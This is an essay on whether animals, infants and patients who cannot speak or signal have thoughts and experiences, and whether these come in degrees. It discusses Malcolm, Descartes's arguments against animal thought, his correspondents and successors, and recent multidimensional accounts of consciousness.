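# Whether thought comes in degrees, and what behaviour can show about minds that cannot report

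## Creatures that cannot say what they think

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether animals think, and comparative psychologists, who study the behaviour and abilities of different species, have run experiments on the question for more than a hundred years. Animals cannot tell anyone what they think or feel, and neither can human infants or some patients with brain injuries. Observers must therefore rely on behaviour and perhaps brain activity. The subject also includes the older idea that there could be a lesser kind of thought than the human kind, which Descartes raised in a letter and then rejected.

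Norman Malcolm gave a much-discussed example in "Thoughtless Brutes", his 1972 presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog misses the turn, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Since the cat is actually in the maple, this remark describes how the dog takes things to be, and it explains why the dog is barking at an empty tree. But the dog cannot confirm or correct the remark.

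People often treat three questions about this dog as one: whether it thinks at all, what exactly it thinks if it does, and whether thinking it feels like anything to the dog.

Someone can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who used Malcolm's dog in arguing that thought requires language, observed in *Turing's Test* that people can often tell that something thinks without discovering any particular thing that it thinks. He had human beings in mind, whom one can usually recognise as thinkers on sight, so the remark does not bear directly on the dog. But even a person who has no doubt that the dog thinks something will find it hard to say exactly what. It may think that a cat is up there, or only something small and furry. It may think of the tree as a tree, or just as the tallest object in the yard. The Internet Encyclopedia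 of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists these as rival descriptions, and the barking fits all of them. Murphy's lecture notes, *Donald Davidson*, include a related worry of Wittgenstein's about time: a dog may expect its master to beat it, but hardly to beat it tomorrow.

Malcolm himself answered that the dog does think so, in an undemanding sense of "think". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, he believed that Descartes had exaggerated the role of propositions in human mental life. He distinguished "the dog believes the cat is up the tree" from "the dog believes *that* the cat is up the tree", and took the second to imply a good deal of logical machinery that a dog lacks and that people often don't use. In the encyclopedia's general article on animal minds, however, Malcolm allows that the dog thinks that the cat is in the tree, and denies only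 that it can entertain the thought, meaning bring it to mind or be struck by it. The accounts differ over whether the dog's belief can be described using "that", but the underlying idea is much the same. A man who steps over the broken stair in his house every night, for example, believes that it is broken, though on most nights the thought never crosses his mind.

Malcolm held that it makes sense to credit people with thoughts they never voice only because they share a language in which speakers can later testify to what they had been thinking. Dogs have no such language. But suppose a rabbit and a squirrel are in a field, and when someone tells a dog to get the rabbit, it chases the rabbit and ignores the squirrel. A dog that regularly does this sort of thing takes some part in human language, and Malcolm thought this was enough to ascribe some thoughts to it by analogy. This seems an odd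 basis for ascribing thought. A fox that has never obeyed a command may hunt the same rabbit with more skill, and it would be strange if the fox thought less than the dog because nobody had trained it.

### Thought and experience

A *thought* is a state that represents something as being so, as a belief does, or as something to bring about, as an intention does. Descartes used the word more broadly, to include sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) define belief in nearly the same way, as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Believing something doesn't require reflecting on it. For example, nearly everyone believes that they have a head, but few people think about it much.

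Most philosophers now class belief as a *propositional attitude*, a state such as believing or wanting whose content a that-clause can give. Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, for example, and another person might fear or doubt the same thing. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animal Minds*, calls the term misguided and speaks of "thoughts" when he means believing, desiring and intending. The wording matters when we ask whether a dog has beliefs, because "propositional attitude" can suggest that believing is a relation to something like a sentence. That would seem to rule out belief in dogs before anyone has studied them.

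A *concept* is an ability to think of something as a certain kind of thing, and a creature that has one can use it in more than one thought. If the dog has the concept of a cat, it can think of the animal it is chasing as a cat, and next week it can think of a different cat, asleep on a wall, as a cat too. A dog that chases any small thing that runs away may have no such concept.

*Experience* means phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it when there is something it is like for that creature to be in a state, such as having a toothache.

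One can be sure about thought and unsure about experience. In an example from the Stanford article on belief, a parent named Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, then does not think about it for several days, until a video about molluscs brings it back to mind. Kai believed it throughout. There was probably nothing it was like to believe it during those days, but that is a separate question from whether Kai believed it. Conversely, one can be quite certain that a newborn's stomach ache hurts and have no opinion on whether newborns believe anything.

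These examples show that the questions are separate, but not that a creature could have experience without any thought. Some philosophers hold that a state is conscious only if the creature has a thought about that state, called a higher-order thought. On their view, an animal incapable of such thoughts would have no experiences.

### What a report adds

A *report* is a sign, spoken or not, that a subject uses to tell others what it thinks or experiences. A nod can be a report, and so can pointing to letters on a board. A wince may be excellent evidence of pain, but it is not a report, because it merely results from the pain and informs others only by accident.

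The line between reporting and other behaviour is less clear than the definition suggests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm held that a child in pain cries without being taught to, and later learns to say "I am in pain" instead. If he was right, reports grow out of behaviour that was not yet reporting, and we should expect to find cases in between. Some animal behaviour may be an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* mentions videos of a dog that uses buttons to "speak". A dog that presses a button for "outside" may be telling its owner what it wants, or it may have learned that pressing the button gets the door opened, as scratching at the door used to. A short video can't show which.

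People judge that others are in pain by observing their behaviour, but nobody finds out that she herself is in pain by noticing that she is screaming. This difference, which Malcolm took from Wittgenstein, is why reports have become the standard evidence for other people's minds. When a patient says that her tooth hurts, her dentist learns it from the only person who did not have to infer it from behaviour.

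Behaviour alone is also a loose guide to thought, because what people do about a belief depends on their other beliefs and wishes. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off the water and does not want to get wet. Malcolm made a similar point about wanting to catch a bus. One man who wants to catch it checks the timetable and finishes his breakfast, while another runs out of the house in a panic, rings the bus company, or prays that the bus will be late. An observer who saw only the first man eating toast would be unlikely to guess what he wanted, but the man could say what it was, even without doing anything about it. People can talk about things that are nowhere near them and have no bearing on what they are doing, so speech matches the range of thought better than any other behaviour does.

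Reports are still fallible. The Stanford article on belief describes a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps it to himself. If an official asked him, he would presumably say the opposite and act accordingly. The article also describes a recently paralysed person whose beliefs no longer show in what she does. She may not speak at all, but it would be a bad mistake to infer from her silence that she has stopped believing anything. People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. A man may insist that he is not jealous when friends who have watched him all evening can see that he is.

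A less obvious weakness is that a report is useful only to someone who knows what the signs mean. In *Turing's Test*, Davidson described two ways to find this out. An observer can watch how a speaker's words relate to the objects and events around them both, or she can notice that the speaker is human and infer that he learned his language in the usual way. Nearly everyone uses the second, quicker way nearly all the time. When a stranger says that he is hungry, his hearers have already assumed that he is a thinker much like themselves, and they learn from his report which thought he has. Reports alone probably could never have shown that other people have minds.

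### Never, not yet, no longer

Animals, infants and some patients with brain injuries all lack reports, but they lack them in different ways.

Animals never acquire a language, with the possible exception of a few that people have trained, so there is no stage of their lives at which we could ask them what they think. But they usually do a great deal that we can observe. They hunt, hide food and avoid places where they were harmed, and dogs bark up trees. This behaviour is hard to interpret because an animal's senses and way of life may be very unlike ours. A dog, for example, may distinguish things in a yard by smell in ways that English has no words for.

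Infants cannot speak yet, but most will report their thoughts freely within a year or two. Some people have therefore treated infants as quite different from animals. Descartes, for one, allowed infants thoughts and denied them to beasts partly on this ground. The later reports are of limited help, however, because a four-year-old does not remember what she thought at six months. Infants progress continuously from no words to many, with no obvious day on which thinking starts. Their behaviour is less varied than a dog's, since a young baby can do little except look, suck, kick and cry.

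Brain injury can leave people unable to use the language they once had, or unable to use it to report. A stroke may cause aphasia, a loss of language, in which someone cannot put a sentence together but can still dress, cook and find the way home. A person with locked-in syndrome understands everything but has lost almost all movement. Such patients often keep enough control of their eyes to answer questions by blinking or looking up, and can report again once somebody notices this. A patient in a vegetative state is awake at times, with open eyes, but shows no sign of awareness at the bedside. This patient certainly once had a full human mind, with all its concepts. It is hard to tell what has survived, because there may be hardly any behaviour to judge from, and a patient whose mind is gone can look exactly like one who has only lost the ability to move.

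An argument that works for one group may fail for another. If thought requires having learned a language, that counts against thought in dogs and babies, but not in locked-in patients. Similarity to adult humans in brain and body supports the case for babies more than the case for octopuses. A patient who follows an instruction must understand words, which tests for wild animals cannot assume.

### Two problems

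One question is whether minds come in degrees. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Glock distinguished three positions on animal thought. *Lingualism* denies that creatures without language have thoughts. What he called *mentalism* holds that they have thoughts that differ from human ones only in degree. Glock defended the intermediate view, which he attributed to common sense and to Wittgenstein, that animals can have thoughts of a simple kind.

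The phrase "only in degree" doesn't specify what there is less of. A dog surely has fewer beliefs than its owner, but it may have each of them fully, just as someone with only one coat owns it fully. A stranger suggestion is that the dog's states are only somewhat beliefs, or that a creature could be only somewhat conscious. Davidson, who is usually counted among those who deny that animals think, wrote in *Turing's Test* that it makes most sense "to think of thoughtfulness as a matter of degree", as with a developing child. He did not explain in that paper what a low degree of thoughtfulness would be.

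Whether a creature has beliefs may be partly a matter of how we use the word. The philosopher Fred Dretske considered marine bacteria that carry tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets represent, in his sense, the direction of safer water, but he denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because they cannot learn by association and have no integrated set of such systems to steer their behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered it a boundary dispute about terminology how rich that set must be before the word "belief" applies. This view is reasonable for belief but much harder to accept for experience, because it does not seem that anyone could settle whether a creature is in pain by deciding how to use a word.

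The other problem is how behaviour could show that a creature has thoughts or experiences, of whatever degree. Murphy's notes on Davidson describe the hammer orchid, a flower with a lip that resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and carry off its pollen. The wasp and Malcolm's dog behave in much the same way, since each spends its efforts on the wrong object. Yet most people would say that the dog is mistaken about where the cat is, while Murphy denies that the wasp has any belief that could be mistaken. If the two really differ, something the dog does, or would do, ought to reveal it. For example, the dog might leave the oak at once if it heard a rustle in the maple.

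How much such behaviour could establish depends on what belief is. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. If they are right, a dog with a wide enough range of the relevant dispositions has the belief, and there is nothing further to discover. Representationalists hold that a believer must have an inner representation that plays the right role in its mental life. On their view, the dog's barking is evidence of such a representation but not proof, because a different mechanism might have produced it.

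Behaviour seems to be even weaker evidence of conscious experience than of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that the topic remained controversial among scientists, even taboo, through decades of inventive experiments on what animals can do, while most people still considered it common sense that many animals have conscious experiences.

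## Descartes on a less perfect kind of thought

René Descartes denied that animals think, and he used the word "thought" for much more than beliefs and intentions. In the *Meditations* he described a thinking thing as one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and feels. He divided all of this between intellect and will, as Hatfield explains in *Animals* (2008), and he counted sensation as a form of intellect. In 1640 he told his friend Marin Mersenne that pain exists only in the understanding. He said that animals make the movements that go with pain in us, but without the pain. So a creature without thought in his sense has no experience either.

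Most earlier philosophers had placed animals somewhere between minds and machines. Aristotle's medieval followers credited them with a "sensitive soul", which could perceive and feel but not reason, and which died with the body. Ibn Sina added a power by which a sheep grasps that a wolf is its enemy, although it cannot see enmity. Descartes rejected this kind of soul. He thought the world contains only minds, which think, and bodies, which have only shape, size, position and motion, so an animal must either have a mind or be a machine.

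### Two tests

In Part Five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that looked like a human and copied human actions as closely as was practical. He thought two tests would still show that it was a machine.

One test is language. Such a machine might utter words, and might even ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out when you touch it in another. But it could not arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The other test is action. A machine might do some things better than people, but it would fail at others, because its parts would need a special arrangement for each thing it did. Reason, by contrast, is "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations". Descartes thought it practically impossible for one machine to have enough parts to cope with every situation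 in life.

Descartes believed that animals fail both tests. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, so they have the organs for speech, but they never show that they are thinking what they say. People born deaf are less equipped for speech than these birds, yet they invent their own signs. Bees build honeycombs better than any person could but do badly at most other tasks, which suggested to him that they build without using reason.

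Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, illustrates the second test with a wasp that stocks its burrow with a paralysed cricket. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. This repetition makes the behaviour look like a fixed routine rather than forethought. However, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who made these observations, also found a colony whose wasps gave up the inspection after two or three rounds.

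Most commentators think Descartes meant the tests both to expose machines and to prove the presence of reason in anything that passed. Newman argues that he meant them only to expose machines. On this reading, a machine that passed might simply be a very good one, and Descartes did say that a machine made by God could move in more ways than he could imagine.

Neither test could detect a small amount of reason. A creature whose reason worked in some situations but not in others would fail the second test, just as a clock does. Descartes considered whether animals might have less reason than people, but concluded that they have none, because speaking takes very little reason and even stupid and insane people can do it. But this shows only that someone can speak with less reason than most people have, and a dog might have some reason but far less than those people do.

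He also had a general ground for thinking that a creature could not have only a little reason. Early in the *Discourse* he says he likes to believe that reason is complete in every person. He was following the common opinion of philosophers that things of the same kind can differ in degree only in their accidental features, such as how quick someone's memory is, and not in what makes them the kind of thing they are.

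### The letter to the Marquess of Newcastle

Descartes returned to the subject on 23 November 1646, in a letter to William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle, which Jonathan Bennett translates in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). He conceded that some animals are stronger than people and some may be cunning enough to deceive the shrewdest of us. But he held that they equal or surpass us only in things we do without the guidance of thought. He noted that we often walk or eat without thinking about it, and that when we fall, we put our hands in front of our heads even if we have firmly decided not to. He had also heard that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across rivers they would drown in if awake.

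These examples show that a person can act skilfully without thinking about what she is doing, but they are weaker evidence that a creature could do so without ever having thought. The drivers Newman mentions change gear without attending to it, but they had to attend when they were learning. The sleepwalker had presumably learned to swim while awake. The outstretched hands are a better example, because nobody thinks out that movement even the first time, but the movement is much simpler than a fox's hunting.

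Descartes then said that only words or other signs could prove that a body contains a thinking soul, and that they must concern some topic that comes up and must not express a passion, such as fear or hunger. He allowed "other signs" to include deaf people. By requiring a topic, he ruled out parrots but not the insane, whose talk is about something even when it makes no sense. By excluding passions, he ruled out cries of joy and everything that people train animals to do. A magpie learns to say hello to its mistress because she gives it a treat each time, so the word only expresses its wish to eat. Dogs, horses and monkeys likewise perform their tricks out of fear, hope or joy.

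The exclusion of passions is the most doubtful of these requirements. Nearly everything that matters to a wild animal concerns food, danger, mates or young. An animal could have many thoughts about these things, and Descartes would discount any sign it made of them as the expression of a passion. His defence was that dogs already express their passions to us, and would express their thoughts too if they had any. But a creature that can express its passions may still be unable to express its thoughts. People with severe aphasia can weep, laugh and groan even when they can't put a thought into words.

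### The oyster argument

Descartes added that animals do many things better than we do, but that a clock also tells the time better than we can by judgement. He thought swallows operate like clocks when they arrive in spring. Dogs and cats scratch the earth as if to bury their excrement but hardly ever do, which he took to show that they act from instinct.

He then allowed his opponents one last suggestion. Since animals' organs are not very different from ours, one might conjecture that some thought goes with them, like the thought we experience in ourselves, "but of a very much less perfect kind". These are the words of the standard English version, in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes Volume 3* (1991). Bennett has "less complete", which may be clearer, since "perfect" used to mean finished or whole. Descartes answered the suggestion in two sentences, which amount to this argument:

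1. If animals think as we do, they have immortal souls as we do.
2. Any reason to believe that some animals have immortal souls is equally a reason to believe that all of them do.
3. It is not credible that oysters and sponges have immortal souls.
4. So it is unlikely that any animal has an immortal soul (from 2 and 3).
5. So it is unlikely that any animal thinks as we do (from 1 and 4).

The first premise comes from Descartes's view that matter can't think. Whatever thinks must then be distinct from the body, and need not die with it. Even if true, this shows only that a thinking soul could outlast the body, not that it will last for ever. Other philosophers disagreed that matter can't think. The Roman poet Lucretius had explained sensation by the movement of very fine atoms, and Thomas Hobbes, Descartes's contemporary, thought sensation was only matter acting on matter. Hatfield points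 out that nobody has yet explained how matter produces conscious sensation, but few philosophers today would infer that a dog in pain must have an immortal soul.

The second premise, that thought in some animals implies thought in all of them, is the weakest. Descartes had just considered one reason to attribute thought to animals, which is that they have organs like ours, and this reason is much better for some animals than for others. A dog has eyes, ears and a large brain, whereas an oyster has no head and a sponge has no nerves. Someone who attributes thought to dogs because of their organs therefore has little or no reason to attribute it to sponges.

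Descartes might answer that the animals between a dog and a sponge form a series with no obvious place where souls could begin. Philosophers still argue about whether there must be a sharp line between creatures with minds and those without, but not knowing where a line falls is no reason to think that the two ends of the series are alike. Descartes drew a line between human beings and all other animals because human beings talk. So he accepted that evidence could favour thought in one species and not in others, and he cannot rule out in advance that different evidence would favour thought in dogs.

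Nearly everyone will grant Descartes the third premise, but his own philosophy supports it less than one might expect. If the soul is separate from the body, a simple body is not obviously less suited to having one than a complicated body. The second and third premises together show only that nobody has a good reason to believe that animals have immortal souls. To conclude that animals are unlikely to have them, one must already presume that such souls are rare.

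Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not clearly answer the suggestion that animals have a much less perfect kind of thought, because the reply is about animals that think "as we do". A defender could say that "as we do" means "consciously" rather than "as well as we do". The argument would then also need the premise that anything with any conscious thought has the same kind of soul as a human being. Hatfield finds grounds for this elsewhere in Descartes, who held that intellect is the one essential property of a mind, so every mind must have it. Descartes also held that the will is essentially unlimited, so an animal with any will would be as free as a person.

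His opponents denied this further premise. According to Hatfield, some seventeenth-century writers proposed minds that had sensation and appetite but no understanding, and others proposed minds that could reason about particular things but had no general concepts. Hatfield asks why God could not have created such minds, and notes that Descartes allowed degrees of perfection in the intellect.

Descartes also accepted something like imperfect thought in human beings. About ten weeks after writing to Newcastle, he told the diplomat Pierre Chanut that before birth we feel joy, love, sadness and hatred, but only as sensations or "very confused thoughts". He said the soul was then so attached to matter that it could attend to things only through the impressions it received. He would have added that an unborn child has a complete human soul, which will think more clearly later. Still, he evidently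 did not find the idea of a lesser sort of thought incoherent. He rejected it for animals because they would need souls to have it.

### The correspondence with Henry More

Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher, put some of these objections to Descartes directly. *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine* (Cohen, 1936) translates the parts of their letters about animals. In December 1648 More wrote that he hated nothing in Descartes's philosophy so much as the "deadly and murderous" opinion that animals are unfeeling machines. He described a hungry dog that steals food and slinks away with its head low, as if it knew it had done wrong. More also saw that the doctrine protected the immortality of the human soul. He asked why Descartes, if he had to choose between making animals machines and giving them immortal souls, did not give them souls, as Pythagoras and Plato had.

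Descartes replied in February 1649, more cautiously than before. He was still certain that nobody could prove animals think, but he did not think anyone could prove they don't, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. Cohen contrasts this with his earlier replies to objections to the *Meditations*, where he claimed to have a strict proof that animals lack thought, which nobody had refuted.

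He now weighed probabilities instead. He found only one reason to believe that animals think, which was that they have eyes, ears and other sense organs like ours and so seem to feel as we do. He gave several reasons against it. He thought it more likely that worms, gnats and caterpillars move as machines do than that they all have immortal souls. He also argued that animal bodies contain all the nerves and muscles needed to produce their movements without thought, as human bodies do in convulsions, and that since people can build automata, nature could produce much better ones. The reason he considered most important was that no animal had ever used real language, "the one certain indication" of thought hidden in a body.

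More answered in March that dogs nod with their tails, bark softly for food at table, and touch their master's elbow with a paw when he has forgotten them. He also pointed out that babies cry, laugh and get angry but do not speak for many months, yet Descartes believed they had rational souls. In April Descartes replied that wagging tails merely accompany passions. He said he judged that babies had minds only because he saw that they were of the same nature as adults, whereas animals never grow up to show any certain sign of thought.

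This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that a lack of language does not by itself show that thought is absent, and that similarity can count as evidence of thought. Descartes believed that babies think, although they give no sign that would satisfy him, because they resemble creatures that do give one. An adult dog resembles us less than a baby does, but Descartes himself had used the similarity between animals' organs and ours to state the case for animal thought.

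Some scholars doubt that Descartes denied feeling to animals. He ended the February letter by saying that he did not deny them life, or even sensation so far as it depends on a bodily organ, and he had told Newcastle about the hopes and fears of magpies and dogs. Cottingham, in *Brute to the Brutes* (1978), is the best-known defender of the view that Descartes's animals feel but do not think. Hatfield replies that Descartes used these words for states of the animal's body, and that in 1638 he had called animals automata without any real feeling. Hatfield also notes that Descartes offered More his opinion as a comfort to people who eat meat, which would be odd if he believed that animals felt pain when slaughtered. Hatfield's reading seems more likely.

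Descartes had a better argument against lesser thought than the one about oysters. Newman reconstructs it as an appeal to simplicity. Bodily mechanisms are enough to explain what animals do when they don't seem to be reasoning. Mechanisms are also the best explanation when animals do seem to be reasoning, because the skill disappears in other situations. We should not believe in things that explain nothing, so we should not believe in animal souls, perfect or imperfect. This argument bears on the conjecture without depending on immortality or on treating all animals alike.

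Descartes never had the physiology to support his mechanical account of animal behaviour. The theologian Antoine Arnauld found it incredible that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eyes could make the sheep run away without the help of any soul. Other critics offered to bet that no mechanical explanation was possible. Descartes told a correspondent in 1645 that he had begun a treatise on animals more than fifteen years earlier but had not yet had the chance to make some of the observations it needed.

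### Montaigne, Leibniz, Hume and Darwin

Descartes wrote to Newcastle partly to reject the view of Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist. In his *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, which Newman quotes, Montaigne wrote that we must infer "from like results like faculties". A later edition added that richer results show richer faculties, so animals may work by the same reason as we do or by a better one. Montaigne thought that people were vain to rank themselves above animals, and that some people differ more from each other than they do from animals. He did not think of animal minds as imperfect human ones. Newman replies on Descartes's behalf that the same result can have different causes, just as the last domino in a row falls in the same way whether a lever or a person pushed the first.

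Newman also cites a letter of 1630 in which Descartes wrote that a dog whipped a few times while a violin played would learn to howl and flee whenever it heard the tune. He thought the dog's bodily machinery could explain this. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz used a similar example in the *Monadology* (1714), where a dog sees the stick it was beaten with, remembers the pain and runs. Leibniz credited the dog with perception and memory, but not with reason. He added that people act the same way in three quarters of what they do, as when they expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has.

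Leibniz could say this because he thought that some perceptions, which he called minute perceptions, are too faint or confused to notice. He argued that someone who hears the roar of the sea must hear each wave a little, since a hundred thousand nothings cannot add up to something. He thought that Descartes's followers had denied souls to animals because they ignored perceptions that the perceiver is not aware of. He held that every soul perceives, some more distinctly than others, which gives "less perfect" the definite meaning of "less distinct". He also held that even animal souls never perish, though only minds that know themselves are immortal in the sense that matters to religion. The argument about the waves is not conclusive, because although each wave must affect the ear, that effect need not be a perception.

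David Hume drew a different lesson from such dogs in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Animals behave as we do, so he inferred that the causes inside them are like ours. He therefore made it a rule that any explanation of an ability people share with animals must apply to both. Hume noticed that many philosophers explained ordinary human beliefs by reasoning too subtle for any animal or child to follow. A dog that hears anger in its master's voice and expects a beating has surely not reasoned this way. Hume concluded that people usually don't either, and that both rely on habit formed by experience. He made animals and people more alike chiefly by taking a humbler view of human reasoning. His rule depends on an argument from analogy, and Descartes would have replied that the resemblance stops at language.

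Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between human beings and the higher animals, great as it is, is "one of degree and not of kind". He thought that the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape was much wider than the gap between an ape and a man, yet was filled by countless intermediate steps. Darwin's theory also gave a reason, which Montaigne and Hume had lacked, to expect similar minds in animals with similar bodies, since both could be inherited from a common ancestor. It undermines the second premise of the oyster argument too, because our closer relatives are more likely to share our abilities. But gradual descent does not show that every ability existed to some small degree all the way back, since the ancestors of birds, for example, had forelimbs long before any of them could fly at all.

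## What it means for thought or experience to come in degrees

Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind can mean several things, and so can Descartes's phrase "less perfect". Someone who says that thought comes in degrees may mean that one creature can have more of it than another, that for some creatures there is no definite answer to whether they think, or that thinking involves several abilities, which different creatures have in different proportions. People who deny that thought comes in degrees often mean that human thought is a different kind of thing from whatever goes on in a dog. These are separate claims, but people arguing about animal minds often shift from one to another.

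### Amounts and borderline cases

A *degreed property* is one that some things can have more of than others. A *borderline case* of a property is something that neither determinately has nor determinately lacks it. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Lee distinguishes these ideas using the examples of mass, trees, warmth and quarks.

A property can come in degrees, have borderline cases, do both, or do neither. Mass comes in degrees, since a brick has more of it than a feather, but it seems to have no borderline cases, since even the feather definitely has some. Being a tree has borderline cases, such as a tall shrub with several stems, which may be neither clearly a tree nor clearly not one. But it doesn't come in degrees, since an oak is not more of a tree than an ash is. (People might call an oak "more of a tree" than a banana plant, but they would mean that it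 is more typical.) Warmth comes in degrees and also has borderline cases, such as bathwater that has been standing for a while. Being a quark does neither.

Whether experience comes in degrees is a separate question from whether it has borderline cases. An insect might definitely have experience, but very little of it. Or a snail might be a borderline case, even though no creature that has experience has more of it than any other. Whether experience can have borderline cases is itself disputed.

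It is easy to confuse having borderline cases with coming in degrees. IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, an article for general readers, observes that the criteria for perceiving are vague and have many borderline cases, and adds that "they might even be said to come in degrees". The word "even" marks this as a further claim. The article calls viruses a borderline case of things that respond selectively to their surroundings, but that alone does not put viruses below bacteria on a scale of responsiveness.

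Things that differ in kind can also differ in how much they have of something they share. Water and ice differ in kind, in an ordinary sense, but both contain heat, and ice in a freezer contains less of it than the same mass of water in a kettle. Human and animal thought could likewise differ in kind and still share something that humans have more of.

Belief also comes in degrees of confidence, but these have little to do with how fully something counts as a believer. A commuter who is only sixty per cent sure that her train is running still fully has that attitude. A dog could be entirely confident that the cat is up the oak and still be a doubtful example of a believer, if this state did nothing except make it bark. A dog that hesitates between two trees may be unsure where the cat went, but its hesitation is no sign that it is less of a thinker and, if anything, suggests that it has considered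 both trees.

Dispositionalists can explain fairly easily how a creature could be more or less of a believer, since it could have many or only a few of the dispositions that go with a belief. A dog might bark up the oak, for example, but show no surprise when the cat comes out of the maple. The idea is harder for representationalists to apply, since an inner representation that the cat is up the oak seems to be either there or not. But they could say that the representation guides more of one creature's behaviour than another's. So anyone who asks whether belief comes in degrees needs to say what they take belief to be.

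### More conscious, or conscious of more?

Doctors who treat brain injuries often speak of levels of consciousness. They place patients on a scale with coma at one end, conscious wakefulness at the other and various grades in between. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen criticised this practice in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). One of their objections is that the property of being conscious does not allow of more and less:

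1. To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view.
2. Nothing that has a subjective point of view has more of one than anything else that does.
3. So no conscious creature is more conscious than another.

They accepted that one person can be conscious of more things than another. A sighted person is conscious of colours that a blind person is not, but it would be absurd to say that the blind person is less conscious.

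The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) similarly argues that it makes no sense to talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness. It accepts that a person can be only partly awake, or may barely make out a shape in the twilight. But it holds that any mental state either is phenomenally conscious or is not, and that there is definitely something it is like to be half awake.

Lee replies that something can be all-or-nothing in this way and still come in degrees, as mass does. Everything either has mass or lacks it, and a feather definitely has it, but a brick has more. Similarly, it may definitely be like something to be half awake, and the half-awake person may still have less experience than she will when fully awake. The remark about being half awake therefore rules out a borderline case but leaves open whether consciousness comes in amounts.

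This shows that "no degrees" doesn't follow from "either conscious or not", but it doesn't show that consciousness resembles mass. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen could still insist that nobody has more of a point of view than anybody else. The comparison with blindness supports them only in showing that having more kinds of experience is not the same as being more conscious. But a patient coming round from an anaesthetic differs from her waking self in more than the number of things she notices, since everything may seem dim to her at once. One could describe her as less conscious or as fully conscious of a dim and muddled scene, and it isn't obvious which description is right.

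People often describe a conscious creature as one with the lights on inside. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee points out that consciousness in this metaphor could be either the light or the lit room. The light stands for subjectivity, or whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and the room stands for what it feels like to be that creature. A sighted person's room has things in it that a blind person's lacks, but nobody would infer that the sighted person's light is brighter. The patient's light might really be dimmer, though, since a light can be dim and still be on.

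### Five dimensions

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen also objected that a single scale leaves out too much, because conscious states vary in several ways at once. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, extended this objection to other species, where they expected even greater variation. They wrote that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense".

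They proposed five dimensions instead of a scale. Perceptual richness is the amount of detail in an animal's conscious perception. It has to be judged separately for each sense, because elephants probably experience smells in much more detail than people do, and sights in less. Evaluative richness concerns good and bad feelings. One animal may constantly register small changes in its body and surroundings as better or worse, while another reacts only to large ones.

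Unity is the integration of experience at a single time. Birds may have less of it than mammals, since they have nothing like the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the human brain. A pigeon that learns a task with one eye can perform it with the other when the stimulus appears in the lower front part of its visual field, where it looks when it pecks, but nearly all pigeons fail when the stimulus appears above or to the side. Temporality is integration across time, which covers both seeing leaves move continuously and remembering last week. Selfhood is an animal's awareness of itself as distinct from the world. Each species has a profile consisting of its position on every dimension.

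The proposal clearly improves on a single scale, but it does not show that consciousness lacks degrees. Lee argues that a property can vary along several dimensions and still come in degrees. Health is an example. It may be impossible to say whether a runner with asthma is healthier than a man with clear lungs and a weak heart, but both are healthier than they would be if they also had pneumonia.

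Birch and colleagues accept this reasoning for vision. They divide visual richness into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can detect, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. They say that if one species does better than another on all three, it has richer visual experience overall. The same reasoning seems to apply to a whole profile.

### Four invented creatures

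An example shows what can and cannot be ranked in such cases. Suppose psychologists score four creatures from 1 to 3 on memory span, how freely they recombine concepts, and how well they respond to evidence against their beliefs.

| Creature | Memory span | Recombination of concepts | Response to counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

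Suppose one creature counts as more of a thinker than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Then A ranks above B, C and D. B ranks above D because it has a better memory and recombines concepts more freely, and the two respond equally badly to counterevidence. C also ranks above D, with a better memory and a better response to counterevidence. But B and C cannot be ranked against each other, because C has a better memory and responds better to counterevidence, while B is much better at recombining concepts. This ranking is a *partial ordering*, since only five of the six pairs can be compared.

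B and C are not equal, even though each has scores that add up to 6. If they were equal, any improvement in B would put it ahead of C. Suppose B's memory score rises to 2.5. B is now a better thinker than it was, but it still trails C on two dimensions and leads on one, so the pair is as hard to rank as before.

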